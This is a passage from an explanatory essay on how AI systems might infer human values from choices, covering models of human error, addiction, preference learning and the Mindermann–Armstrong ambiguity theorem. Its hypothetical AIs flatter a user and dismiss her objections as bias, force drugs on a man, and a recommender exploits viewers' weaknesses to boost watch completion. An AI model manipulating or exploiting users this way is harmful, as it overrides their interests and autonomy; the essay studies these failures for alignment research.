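Ignoring differences in attention is no safer. In Xing's example, three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. With one choice of numbers, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if raters make each comparison equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, because B's wide margin over C raises its score more than A's two narrow margins raise A's.

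### Measuring attention

Xing proposes treating people's choices as measurements whose sensitivity depends on attention. Developers should regard a near-even split in votes as ambiguous, especially when safety is at stake. Collecting more votes is an inefficient remedy, because when the signal is weak, the minimum number needed to tell which answer is better grows roughly as 1/β², where β is attention. Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. A better remedy would be to help raters see the relevant difference and to record other signs of how they chose, such as how long they took.

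Two tests bear on the proposal. The first used votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare language models. If each model has a single score, the log odds of A beating B plus the log odds of B beating C must equal the log odds of A beating C. Xing examined 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models and found that 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds, measured by squared size, did not fit any set of scores. Sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty.

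This is good evidence against a single score for each model but weak evidence about attention. The misfit is small, and combining votes from different people on different prompts could produce it even if everyone paid full attention, as Xing acknowledges. Counting ties as half a win for each model also weakened the result, to a p-value of 0.06.

In the second test, the right answers were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference in closeness on the log odds of choosing a bar varied sixfold between people. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while response time carried a little (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Each extra second of looking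 at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as a full step in closeness. However, people may also look longer at a bar they already intend to choose.

So measurements beyond the choice itself can help, at least in a task where the experimenter sets the correct answer, but nobody can set how much a person really values an answer. Response time in this test also indicated only how large a difference was, not which option was better. By itself, it could not distinguish the first row of the table, where A is better by 1, from the third, where B is better by 1.

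### How objections become biases

An AI whose model puts no restrictions on human error can explain away its own influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman chooses flattering answers over blunt ones 27% of the time. After a month with an assistant that flatters her, she chooses them 73% of the time, so her log odds have risen from about −1 to about 1. With β at 1 throughout, one explanation is that she still values bluntness (Δ = −1) and the assistant has added a default of 2 in favour of flattery. Another is that she valued flattery all along (Δ = 1), but a default of −2, perhaps modesty, held her back until the assistant removed it. Both explanations fit her choices before and after exactly, so those choices can't show whether the assistant manipulated her or removed a bias.

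She might then complain that the assistant has changed her and ask for the old version back. Hausman's list of flaws that can distort preferences, quoted by Infante and colleagues, includes status quo bias, inertia, inattention, myopia and conformity. The AI could attribute her complaint to status quo bias or, if she had thanked it instead, her thanks to conformity. These biases are real, and she may have one of them. But if a theory lets the AI invoke them freely, her sincere objection counts for no more as evidence of her values than the wish the AI induced.

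So neither form of the over-biased theory lets an AI detect manipulation. If the AI assumes that responses never carry information, the responses it induced look no worse as evidence than any others. If it can assign errors freely, it can treat either month as the one that showed her real values, and nothing she says or does will prove it wrong.

Such an AI can't play it safe by leaving people alone whenever it is this unsure, because an assistant has to word its answers somehow, just as the cafeteria director has to put something at the front. If, under its theory, a user's reactions to flattering and plain wording are equally uninformative, the AI has no reason to think that plain wording would help it learn more accurately what she wants.

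## Theories that name particular errors

An AI that can't tell choices influenced by flattery from choices made freely needs a theory that treats the two differently. An intermediate theory does this by specifying when people's behaviour stops being evidence of their values.

Economists have worked out such a theory for addiction. In *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005), Bernheim and Rangel argue that people consume addictive substances sometimes rationally and sometimes by mistake, when a cue triggers the mistake. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, addicts make no mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel's model, from *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), has three premises: addicts often use the drug by mistake, past use makes them sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and they understand and manage this sensitivity.

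Under this theory, an observer learns little about a smoker's values from seeing him light up when he smells smoke outside a pub. The observer learns much more if the smoker walks home the long way to avoid the pub, because he chose the route before the cue could affect him.

### The heroin model, corrected

Armstrong's own diagnosis of his heroin model was that the AI had the wrong theory of expression. In his corrected theory, forced heroin makes the man crave more whatever his values are:

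μ(strongly seeks heroin | U, F) = 1 for every U

If the AI leaves him alone, he still responds as a rational man would.

Suppose the AI again learns everything about his behaviour before it acts. He would crave heroin after an injection and mildly avoid it otherwise. The craving is equally probable under every utility function, so it gives the AI no evidence about which one he has. But only U(−), of the five simple utilities, predicts the mild avoidance, so forcing heroin on him scores −1 and leaving him alone scores +1. The AI therefore has a good reason not to inject him, although the same knowledge led the original AI to do so.

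Conditional utilities make the result less clean. U(++,−) also predicts mild avoidance, and the craving no longer counts for or against it, so the prior has to decide. Armstrong gave U(−) a probability of 0.45 and left no more than 0.1 for all the conditional utilities. Even if the whole 0.1 belonged to U(++,−), forcing would score

(0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2) / (0.45 + 0.1) = −0.45

Leaving him alone would still score 1, because every utility function that fits his behaviour gives it that score. Taylor's objection still applies, because nothing the man does shows how good the forced branch is for him, and a strange enough prior could make it look attractive. But his craving can no longer make a remote possibility certain.

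The corrected theory also helps if the designers were wrong about heroin. Take the earlier prior that gave a probability of 0.45 each to U(++) and U(+) and only 0.1 to U(−−). Forcing heroin on the man at once has an expected score of 1.15. If the AI can first watch him without the drug, at no cost, it will find out which of the three utilities is right and act on it, for an expected score of

0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.55

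So the AI has a reason to watch him first, unlike the over-biased AI. It has to watch before any injection, because afterwards he would crave heroin whatever he had wanted before.

The correction may go too far in one respect. Suppose someone else has already injected the man and he is in severe withdrawal. The corrected theory gives no weight to his begging, so an AI that knows he used to avoid heroin will withhold it, even if a dose would be the kindest treatment available.

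### Setting suspect choices aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives a more general version of this approach. It describes each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time, the wording or the default. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, the method leaves the options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel warn that conflicts might be so common across all conceivable situations that choices become almost useless as a guide. An analyst may therefore have to exclude some situations, such as those that confuse or manipulate the person.

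This method needs no scores when applied to the heroin model. The man chooses heroin in one situation and refuses it in the other, so neither option is better if both situations count. If the analyst excludes the situation in which somebody has injected him, abstaining is better.

The difficulty is justifying the removal. Bernheim and Rangel's main test is whether the person has misunderstood the options, perhaps because they overlooked something, forgot it or forecast the consequences badly. Evidence of the misunderstanding should come from something other than the choices themselves. In their example, a person chooses x when somebody describes the options aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or a brain scan shows damage to the person's visual circuits, we should go by the choice of x. They define a mistake as a choice, made in a suspect situation,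 that conflicts with the person's choices in other situations. American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left make a mistake in this sense.

This is a good answer to the circularity that Bernheim later warned about, because an analyst can establish that a room was dark without knowing what anyone in it prefers. Addiction is a harder case. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence that repeated drug use damages a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so that it malfunctions when those cues are present. They conclude that choices made away from the cues, such as commitments made in advance, are a better guide. But someone in withdrawal may fully understand their options, including that a dose will end their pain.

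Using the example of a paralysing anxiety attack, they suggest that the analyst should predict what someone would choose if they felt the anxiety but could still think clearly. The analyst should not rely on what a calm person would choose, because a calm person doesn't feel the anxiety. An AI that applied this method to withdrawal could take the man's pain into account without treating his craving as a considered judgement.

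Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking people which of their choices should count fails when those choices change over time. Suppose that on Monday a woman picks a salad for Tuesday's lunch, and on Tuesday she picks cake. Some people would respect the Monday choice because temptation is weaker from a distance, while others think she appreciates the cake properly only when it is in front of her. Asking her on Monday which choice should count doesn't settle this, because her answer is another choice made from a distance and can be questioned in the same way.

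For cases without hard evidence, they propose provisionally treating a situation as suspect and checking how much the conclusions change when it is left out. An AI could do the same with situations it arranged itself.

### Working back through a known error

Setting a choice aside loses whatever it might have revealed. Bernheim and Rangel mention the alternative of working out what the person thought the options were and reinterpreting the choice accordingly, but they suspected that the science of the time usually couldn't do this. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) did it for simulated people in a very simple world in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

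Their world is a grid of streets with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. The people in it can have false beliefs, for instance about whether a shop is open, and can discount the future hyperbolically. The model divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. Evans and colleagues call people Naive if they don't foresee that they will change their minds as a reward gets closer, and Sophisticated if they do.

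Suppose Alice is Naive, donuts are worth 10 to her, a meal at the cafe is worth 20, and k is 1. The nearest donut shop is 9 steps away. The cafe is 13 steps away, and the shortest route passes a second donut shop after 10 steps. At the start, the cafe has a discounted value of 20/14, or 1.43, and the nearest donuts have a discounted value of 10/10, or 1, so she sets off for the cafe. At the door of the second shop, the donuts are worth 10 and the cafe, three steps further on, is worth only 20/4, or 5, so she buys donuts. Beth has the same values but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the second shop. If that route is 16 steps long, the cafe is worth 20/17, or 1.18, when she sets out, which is still more than the nearest donuts.

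An observer sees only Alice's route. For many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rate, foresight and random noise, the inference program computes how likely each would be to produce that route, then applies Bayes' rule. It infers that Alice either acts very randomly or is Naive. If she is Naive, she must like the cafe more than donuts, because she set off towards it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way. With the invented numbers, she would have walked past the donut shop if the meal at the cafe were worth more than 40.

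Beth's route is more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She might be avoiding temptation, or she might have gone for noodles and settled for the cafe. Telling her beforehand that the shop is closed would help distinguish the two explanations.

In a third example, the same person buys donuts twice and eats at the cafe once, getting there by Beth's roundabout route. A noisy-rational model infers that she prefers donuts and treats the cafe meal as noise. The program by Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because someone who liked donuts better would have had little reason to take the detour.

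They also asked people to interpret the routes. The 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and who knew that her beliefs were accurate, rated temptation as the most plausible explanation, whether she gave in to it or avoided it. Two smaller groups without that background wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three that fitted best according to the program. In the third example, 54% of 50 people thought that the walker preferred the cafe.

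That last figure is weak support for the program, since an even split is within its stated margin of error of 7 percentage points. It is better evidence against simply counting choices, which would have favoured donuts. Even perfect agreement would only show that the program interprets behaviour as people do, and people may be wrong. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a better standard than human judgement. Their model also treats the walker's undiscounted values as her real ones, but Bernheim and Rangel thought that choices could not settle whether they are.

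The theory of Evans and colleagues could be used to recognise one kind of influence, although they did not study an AI that influences the walker. Suppose a navigation assistant leads Alice to the door of the donut shop, and compare her with a woman for whom donuts are worth 20 and the cafe 10. Both would buy donuts at the door, but if they chose their own routes from the start, Alice would set off for the cafe and the other woman for the nearest donuts. The purchase therefore has the same probability under opposed values if the assistant leads them to the door, but clearly different probabilities if they choose their own routes. This meets the definition of a detectable manipulation, and the assistant does not need prior information about which woman it is leading.

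### Errors that reveal values

Alice's weakness for nearby donuts makes her harder to understand, but Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that errors often make people easier to understand, provided that the observer knows what the error is.

One study simulated people who plan by the standard method in reinforcement learning, which values each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. The study then altered one part of the method at a time to produce eight kinds of error, including random noise, optimism, loss aversion and several forms of short-sightedness. An observer that knew the kind and strength of the error tried to infer each simulated person's reward from their actions. In small, randomly generated worlds, every error except the one modelled on loss aversion made the reward easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's,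 at some strength and with enough data.

An example with a person walking on thin ice, who sometimes slips sideways, shows why. Near a hole, a rational walker steps away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from that step which reward they want. An optimistic walker ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. Drivers had one of four sets of preferences, so identifying the right set would give an observer two bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The most far-sighted drivers merged between two cars in much the same way whatever their preferences, so their behaviour revealed less than 0.01 bits. The most short-sighted drivers revealed about one bit, because those who cared most about speed tried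 to overtake by going off the road.

They also proved that the difference can be as large as possible. In some worlds, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a noisy chooser's full set of choice probabilities identifies it exactly. If abstaining is always better for a smoker, a rational smoker abstains every time, however much is at stake. A smoker who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 buys cigarettes 27% of the time if abstaining is better by one unit and 5% of the time if it is better by three, so how often he lapses shows how strongly he prefers to abstain.

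These benefits depend on having a theory that is at least roughly right. When the observer treated people with other errors as noisy-rational, it could do worse than if it had learned nothing and kept its prior, much like the AI in the original heroin model. But in many cases, an observer that assumed the right kind of error at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer that confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a few steps ahead.

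Chan and colleagues simulated all of these people, partly because nobody knows a real person's reward well enough to check the answer. The observer also didn't influence anyone. The results are a strong argument for modelling people's errors, but they don't show that anyone has a good enough model of the errors real people make.

### How much a response can reveal

The same measure of information can also be used to compare the three kinds of theory. Neither Armstrong nor Chan and colleagues made this comparison, and it is only an illustration based on the heroin model. It assumes that the AI considers the five simple utilities equally likely, so identifying the right one would give it log₂(5), or 2.32 bits. The table shows how much the AI expects to learn from the man's response under each theory.

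| Theory | After forcing heroin | After leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| No-bias | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Over-biased, with uninformative responses | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Intermediate | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

There is no single figure for the other kind of over-biased theory, which allows errors of any form, because the result depends on the probability the AI assigns to each error.

Only the intermediate theory gives different figures for the two acts. The AI can infer from this difference that forcing heroin on the man would destroy evidence it could otherwise have. It can do so before it acts and without knowing whether he likes heroin.

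However, a person's response can reveal little about their preferences even when nobody has manipulated them. The far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing because merging was sensible whatever they wanted. A man under anaesthetic reveals nothing, even though he may have asked for the operation.

An AI can also influence people without losing any information. Suppose it threatens a man into stating the exact opposite of what he wants. If its theory accounts for the threat, each answer still identifies one utility function and provides the full 2.32 bits, even though the man is not speaking freely. Some influence could even increase the information. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot learns more. This may be harmless when people agree to it, but an AI that sought only information would have the same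 reason to make people short-sighted without asking them.

A fall in information is a good reason to distrust a response, but it isn't enough for the AI to decide whether an act was manipulative.

### Errors missing from the list

Under an intermediate theory, the AI interprets an error that its designers forgot as a value. Suppose the AI in the heroin model can also inject the man with cocaine, but its designers corrected the theory only for heroin. If he would avoid cocaine when left alone and crave it after an injection, then, as in the original model, only a conditional utility fits his behavior, and the AI injects him.

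An AI that searches for the highest-scoring act will tend to find the gaps in its theory of human error, because an act that produces an intense craving scores highly if the theory omits it. A theory that covers 999 out of 1,000 harmful acts could still lead the AI to the one it misses.

Omissions can be ordinary. Gorman and Armstrong describe a field experiment with a recommendation system in which some people clicked because they had trouble finding what they wanted. If a system's designers had not thought of this, it would treat those clicks as signs of interest and give people more of whatever was confusing them.

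Designers may also disagree about what belongs on the list. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) reports an example from Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the donut model. Someone has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going to the party might reflect a bias, or the person might value living for the moment. Evans thought that telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general.

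The results from Chan and colleagues partly address this objection, since a rough description of an error may be enough. But an observer still has to include roughly the right kind of error, and the same simulations show that it can do very badly if it doesn't. An AI could try to learn the missing errors from data, although Mindermann and Armstrong's proof suggests that behaviour alone won't identify them.

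A better reply is to leave room for errors that nobody has named. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI initially considers a simple mild dislike of cocaine 450 times as likely as the conditional utility U(++,−), now applied to cocaine. It also allows a 10% chance that cocaine produces craving regardless of what a person wants. The craving has a probability of 1 under the conditional utility and 0.1 under the simple dislike, so the odds in favour of the simple dislike fall from 450:1 to 45:1. Forcing cocaine on the man scores about −0.93, against 1 for leaving him alone. Further days of craving don't change the odds, because a single fact about cocaine would explain them all. In this example, the AI wrongly forces cocaine on him only if it puts the chance of such an effect below 1 in 900.

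This protection can also make an AI misread genuine changes in taste. A man who has always avoided olives might try one at a party and then want them every day. His behaviour has the same pattern as the heroin addict's, so an AI with the same doubts about olives would conclude that he still dislikes them. If it has such doubts about everything, its theory becomes over-biased. The designers have to decide how much larger the doubt should be for cocaine than for olives.

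### Knowing people's errors makes them easier to exploit

A theory that tells an AI when people's responses stop reflecting their values also tells it how to get responses that don't. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation system. Each day, the system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and its only goal is for the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features related to what people enjoy, such as genre and storyline, and five related to their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

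exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, compared with 0 for doing something else, so the tricks add nothing to the user's benefit.

In an invented example, a system chooses between two videos. The first suits the user's tastes but uses the wrong tricks, with Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.7. The user finishes it 47% of the time, and watching it is worth 5. The system picks the second, which has Δ_R² = 0.15 and Δ_p² = 0.1. The user finishes it 78% of the time, but watching it is worth −5.

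In the simulation, averaged over 150 users, a system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses got them to finish the video about 77% of the time but left them worse off, with a reward of about −2.4. A system with the same knowledge that always picked the video best matched to the user's preferences got them to finish only 46% of the time but gave them a reward of about +3. Among the systems that aimed for completed videos, the one that started out knowing only preferences did the least harm, and the one that started out knowing only weaknesses began by exploiting them as much as it could.

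Armstrong's (2022) summary of the work, *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, concludes that AIs at every level of power and alignment should learn preferences labelled as preferences rather than biases labelled as biases. He argues that, to get its way, an AI that knows only what people want has to offer them something good, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses has to exploit those weaknesses.

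The simulation supports a narrower conclusion, because its designers assumed that tricks help the system and do nothing for the user. Knowledge of tricks was therefore bound to look bad in a system whose only goal was completed videos. The system that served users well also had information about their weaknesses, and only its goal was different. A system's lack of this information protected users only temporarily. As the other systems learned from what users watched, they all moved towards the behaviour of the fully informed system and its reward of −2.4. Armstrong's original heroin model shows the same thing more starkly, since its AI injects the man without having any concept of error.

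Learning preferences directly does not avoid the need for a theory of error either, because whoever labels the preferences has to decide which choices were mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong accept that an AI can't infer values from behaviour without assumptions about mistakes, and they expect programmers to find these assumptions by trial and error while the AI is still unaligned.

The warning is most useful while designers are still unsure what an AI is aiming for. During that time, they have good reason to teach it what people like before they teach it where people are weak.

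## Whether behaviour alone can show which theory is right

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that an AI cannot work out from behaviour alone which of people's choices were mistakes, however much it sees them do and say. So designers who don't want to choose a theory of error themselves can't rely on the AI to learn one just by watching people.

### One policy, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, including if somebody drugged or threatened them. The observer therefore has nothing left to learn by watching, and its only task is to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, so that p(R) = π.

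Their first theorem states that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. A smoker's behaviour is therefore consistent with loving cigarettes, hating them, or wanting something unrelated, such as to collect umbrellas.

An AI that cannot rule out any reward function also has no safe option. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose. Suppose an AI controls a man's supply of cigarettes, and either every extra cigarette makes him better off by the same amount or every one makes him worse off by that amount. If the AI gives him all the cigarettes or none, it may do the most harm it can.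 If it gives him half, it does half that harm in either case.

Three explanations are especially easy to build from the policy itself.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does in each situation, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Indifferent: produces π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | He smokes, but nothing matters to him |
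| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always does the worst thing |

Mindermann and Armstrong call these explanations degenerate. The rational planner gives a no-bias theory, and the indifferent planner gives an over-biased one in which behaviour is no evidence of values. So two of the three kinds of theory are very easy to construct for any record of behaviour, but an intermediate theory is harder.

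### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory.

Any explanation that fits a person's behaviour must produce their whole policy when its planner is applied to its reward function, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate explanation is just the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is at most slightly more complex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest program for the policy is a million bits long, and that it takes at most 100 bits to turn an explanation into the policy or the policy into a degenerate explanation. Every explanation that fits then needs at least 999,900 bits,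 and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100, so no other explanation can be more than 200 bits shorter than a degenerate one.

The explanation we want probably takes many more bits to specify than the degenerate ones. It has to say how strong each bias is and where it operates, for instance why a number people have just heard seems to influence what they pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. If these details took another 50,000 bits, a standard simplicity prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit, would make the right explanation vastly less probable than the degenerate ones. More data would not help, because the degenerate explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

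This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has written down the right explanation and measured it. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with evidence that judgements about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in some well-known gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A particular division of behaviour into values and errors therefore contains information about whoever made it that the policy alone does not supply. Mindermann and Armstrong add that philosophers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without success, but accept that this is not proof.

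A NeurIPS reviewer of Mindermann and Armstrong's paper called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in their reply convincing. The reviewer thought the result about unavoidable losses added little to Everitt's and the result about simplicity was the main contribution.

One troubling result holds even without the conjecture. Reversing the sign of the reward function in the right explanation, and having the planner reverse it back before using it, produces another explanation that fits all the same behaviour. This second explanation is about as simple as the right one, because the change adds only a few lines of code, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of what they really want. Assuming that people tend to pursue what they value would rule it out. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but the AI's designers still have to supply it.

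Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. If the measure also counts how long a program takes to run, the indifferent planner does well, because it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not a hybrid that treats the person as rational in half of all situations and indifferent in the rest. Someone could also design a programming language in which the right explanation is very short, perhaps a single character, but they would need to know the right explanation already.

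### Why more situations do not help

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, but the kinds of ambiguity they knew about were easier to deal with. For example, doubling every reward is harmless because it changes neither the best policy nor the person's ranking of outcomes. It is a bigger problem when different rankings lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment. A driver who takes the only road to work does not reveal whether she cares more about speed or scenery. We can learn more from her choice if a second road opens, and an observer who sees a rational person in enough different environments can work out that person's ranking.

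This remedy doesn't remove the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong found, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every environment. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the ambiguity to the choice between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could change the relative probability of the two theories. This hardly matters in physics, because an engineer would make the same predictions with either theory, but it matters a great deal with values, because an AI that acts on one explanation of a person's behaviour may do the opposite of an AI that acts on the other.

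Manipulation creates the same ambiguity. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider an AI that can leave a person alone or override their behaviour so that they pursue some new goal perfectly. In the heroin model, three explanations fit what the man does. He may be rational throughout, with values that depend on whether the AI injected him. The drug may have taken over his behaviour in a way that happens to serve his new values. Or he may have disliked heroin all along, and the AI has overridden him. His craving is bad evidence of his values only under the last explanation, and nothing he does can favour that explanation over the others.

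### Six explanations for the same bids

Armstrong later put the argument more briefly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's values and biases together contain more information than their behaviour, or even their full policy, so inferring the values and biases requires information from another source. Mindermann and Armstrong call this additional information normative assumptions.

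*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates this with a man bidding for chocolate. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so it makes sense for him to bid what the chocolate is worth to him. He values his favourite kind at €40 and the other at €30. The auctioneer calls milk chocolate "sweet" and dark chocolate "sour". Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions a random number, either 60 or 0, and this moves the man's bid €10 towards that number.

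| Announcement | Bid if he prefers milk | Bid if he prefers dark |
|---|---|---|
| 60, "sweet" | €50 | €40 |
| 0, "sweet" | €30 | €20 |
| 60, "sour" | €40 | €50 |
| 0, "sour" | €20 | €30 |

Suppose an AI sees the bids in the "prefers milk" column. The obvious explanation is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and is biased by the number he has just heard. But he might instead enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard, in which case he is getting what he wants.

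He might even prefer dark chocolate. Suppose the word "sweet" adds €10 to his bid and "sour" takes €10 off. Before the random number has its effect, he bids 30 + 10 = €40 for milk chocolate, which is worth €30 to him, and 40 − 10 = €30 for dark chocolate, which is worth €40 to him. He therefore bids as if he preferred milk. The words might only bias his bids, or they might change how much he enjoys the chocolate, as a placebo can work on someone who knows about it. This makes six explanations for the same bids.

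| Chocolate he prefers | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

If all six are equally likely, identifying the right one takes log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. Which one is right affects what an AI should give him. It should give him milk if he prefers milk, and dark if he prefers dark and the words only bias his bids. If he prefers dark but the words change his enjoyment, it should give him milk when the bars carry these descriptions and dark when they don't.

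Another experiment could let him choose the number. If he enjoys naming prices near it, he should choose 0, so that he enjoys bidding low. If the number biases him and he knows it, he should choose the price he would have bid anyway. Choosing that price would seem to count against the enjoyment theory, but we could keep the theory by adding that he also enjoys naming his true valuation when someone asks him to pick a number.

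Armstrong argues that this clause looks absurd to us because we already assume a great deal about people, including that they like money and don't care much about random numbers. We also know without working it out that "sour" sounds worse than "savoury". An AI without these assumptions might find the clause simpler than a realistic account of human bias. Similarly, he says, Thor seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations only because our brains make a human-like mind seem simple.

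Experiments like this are still useful because they can rule out particular explanations, but they cannot rule out every explanation in which the man is rational, since someone can always add another clause. Whether the added clauses eventually make such an explanation more complex than the right one depends on the conjecture.

A reader objected to the information argument because behaviour contains a huge amount of information, most of it irrelevant to anyone's values. An account of someone's values and biases might therefore be much shorter than a full account of their behaviour. This is reasonable, since a useful theory does not have to predict every detail. However, the degenerate explanations can leave out the same details. A rational planner with a reward for following a rough policy can produce any rough policy that a realistic theory predicts.

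### When simplicity appears to choose correctly

The heroin model looks like a counterexample. As in the cocaine example, a little doubt about whether people are rational protects the man. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to the no-bias theory and 0.1 to the corrected theory, under which forced heroin makes him crave more whatever his preferences. It assigns 0.45 to the mild dislike U(−), as before, and 0.005 to U(++,−), under which he wants heroin only if someone has injected him. The new probabilities are invented, and Armstrong did not make this calculation.

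The AI then learns that the man would crave heroin after an injection and mildly avoid it otherwise.

| Theory | Utility | Probability beforehand | Fits his behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-bias | U(−) | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 | No |
| No-bias | U(++,−) | 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045 | Yes |
| Corrected | U(−) | 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 | Yes |
| Corrected | U(++,−) | 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | Yes |

The corrected theory with a mild dislike is now ten times as likely as the no-bias theory with the conditional utility. If the AI weighs only these two explanations, forcing heroin on the man scores

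(10 × (−1) + 1 × 2) / 11 = −0.73

and leaving him alone scores 1, so the AI leaves him alone. Including the last row changes the score for forcing only to −0.70. The calculation ignores the other conditional utilities.

The AI started out 90% sure that people make no errors, but it seems to have learned from the man's behaviour that heroin distorts choices. In this small world, a preference for simple values appears to have led it to the right theory of error.

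It did so because of assumptions in the prior. Both surviving explanations make one exception for injected heroin. The no-bias theory puts the exception in the man's values, where the prior makes it 90 times less likely than a simple dislike. The corrected theory puts it in his errors, where the prior makes it only 9 times less likely than having no exception. If the prior used a factor of 90 for both, the two explanations would be equally likely. The man's behaviour cannot show whether the factor for errors should be 9 or 90.

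The AI also considered only one theory of error. Another possible theory is that everyone mildly avoids heroin when left alone, whatever they want, perhaps because they fear needles, and shows their real preference only after an injection. This theory is about as simple as the corrected one, and under it the man's behaviour fits U(++), a strong liking for heroin. In the discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a reader imagined an AI that reasons like this and concludes that people who don't try heroin are making a mistake.

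Suppose the AI assigns equal probability to both theories of error and has no prior about whether people like heroin. If it considers only two explanations, that he mildly dislikes heroin or that he strongly likes it, then forcing heroin on him scores (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 and leaving him alone scores (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the AI injects him. In Armstrong's version, the prior against heroin prevents this, but that prior is itself a normative assumption.

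Simplicity probably also helps less as an AI has more behaviour to explain. In the heroin model, a realistic theory needs only one exception, but real people have many biases, and a realistic theory of them has to describe each one in detail. A no-bias theory can avoid this by assuming that people get a reward for doing whatever they do.

### People do read one another's values

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, even though people infer each other's wishes all the time. Two people who see a man burn his hand on a stove and swear will agree that he did not mean to touch it. If people agree about each other's values and errors, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

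This seems right, and it makes the theorem less discouraging. Designers can give the AI assumptions that people already share, so they do not have to deduce them from behaviour. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that understands human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. When asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong said it would not, but that it would come much closer than other approaches and somebody might be able to refine it.

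Shared assumptions do not settle every case. In the disputed case in *Three anchorings*, Armstrong expects people to pay a rude chocolate vendor less than a polite one. Some would call this a bias because the chocolate is the same, while others would say that politeness is worth paying for.

The assumptions also come from experience of ordinary human life. Armstrong expects them to work less well in unfamiliar situations, and an AI that looks for new ways to influence people may create many of those.

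### Trying to learn the errors

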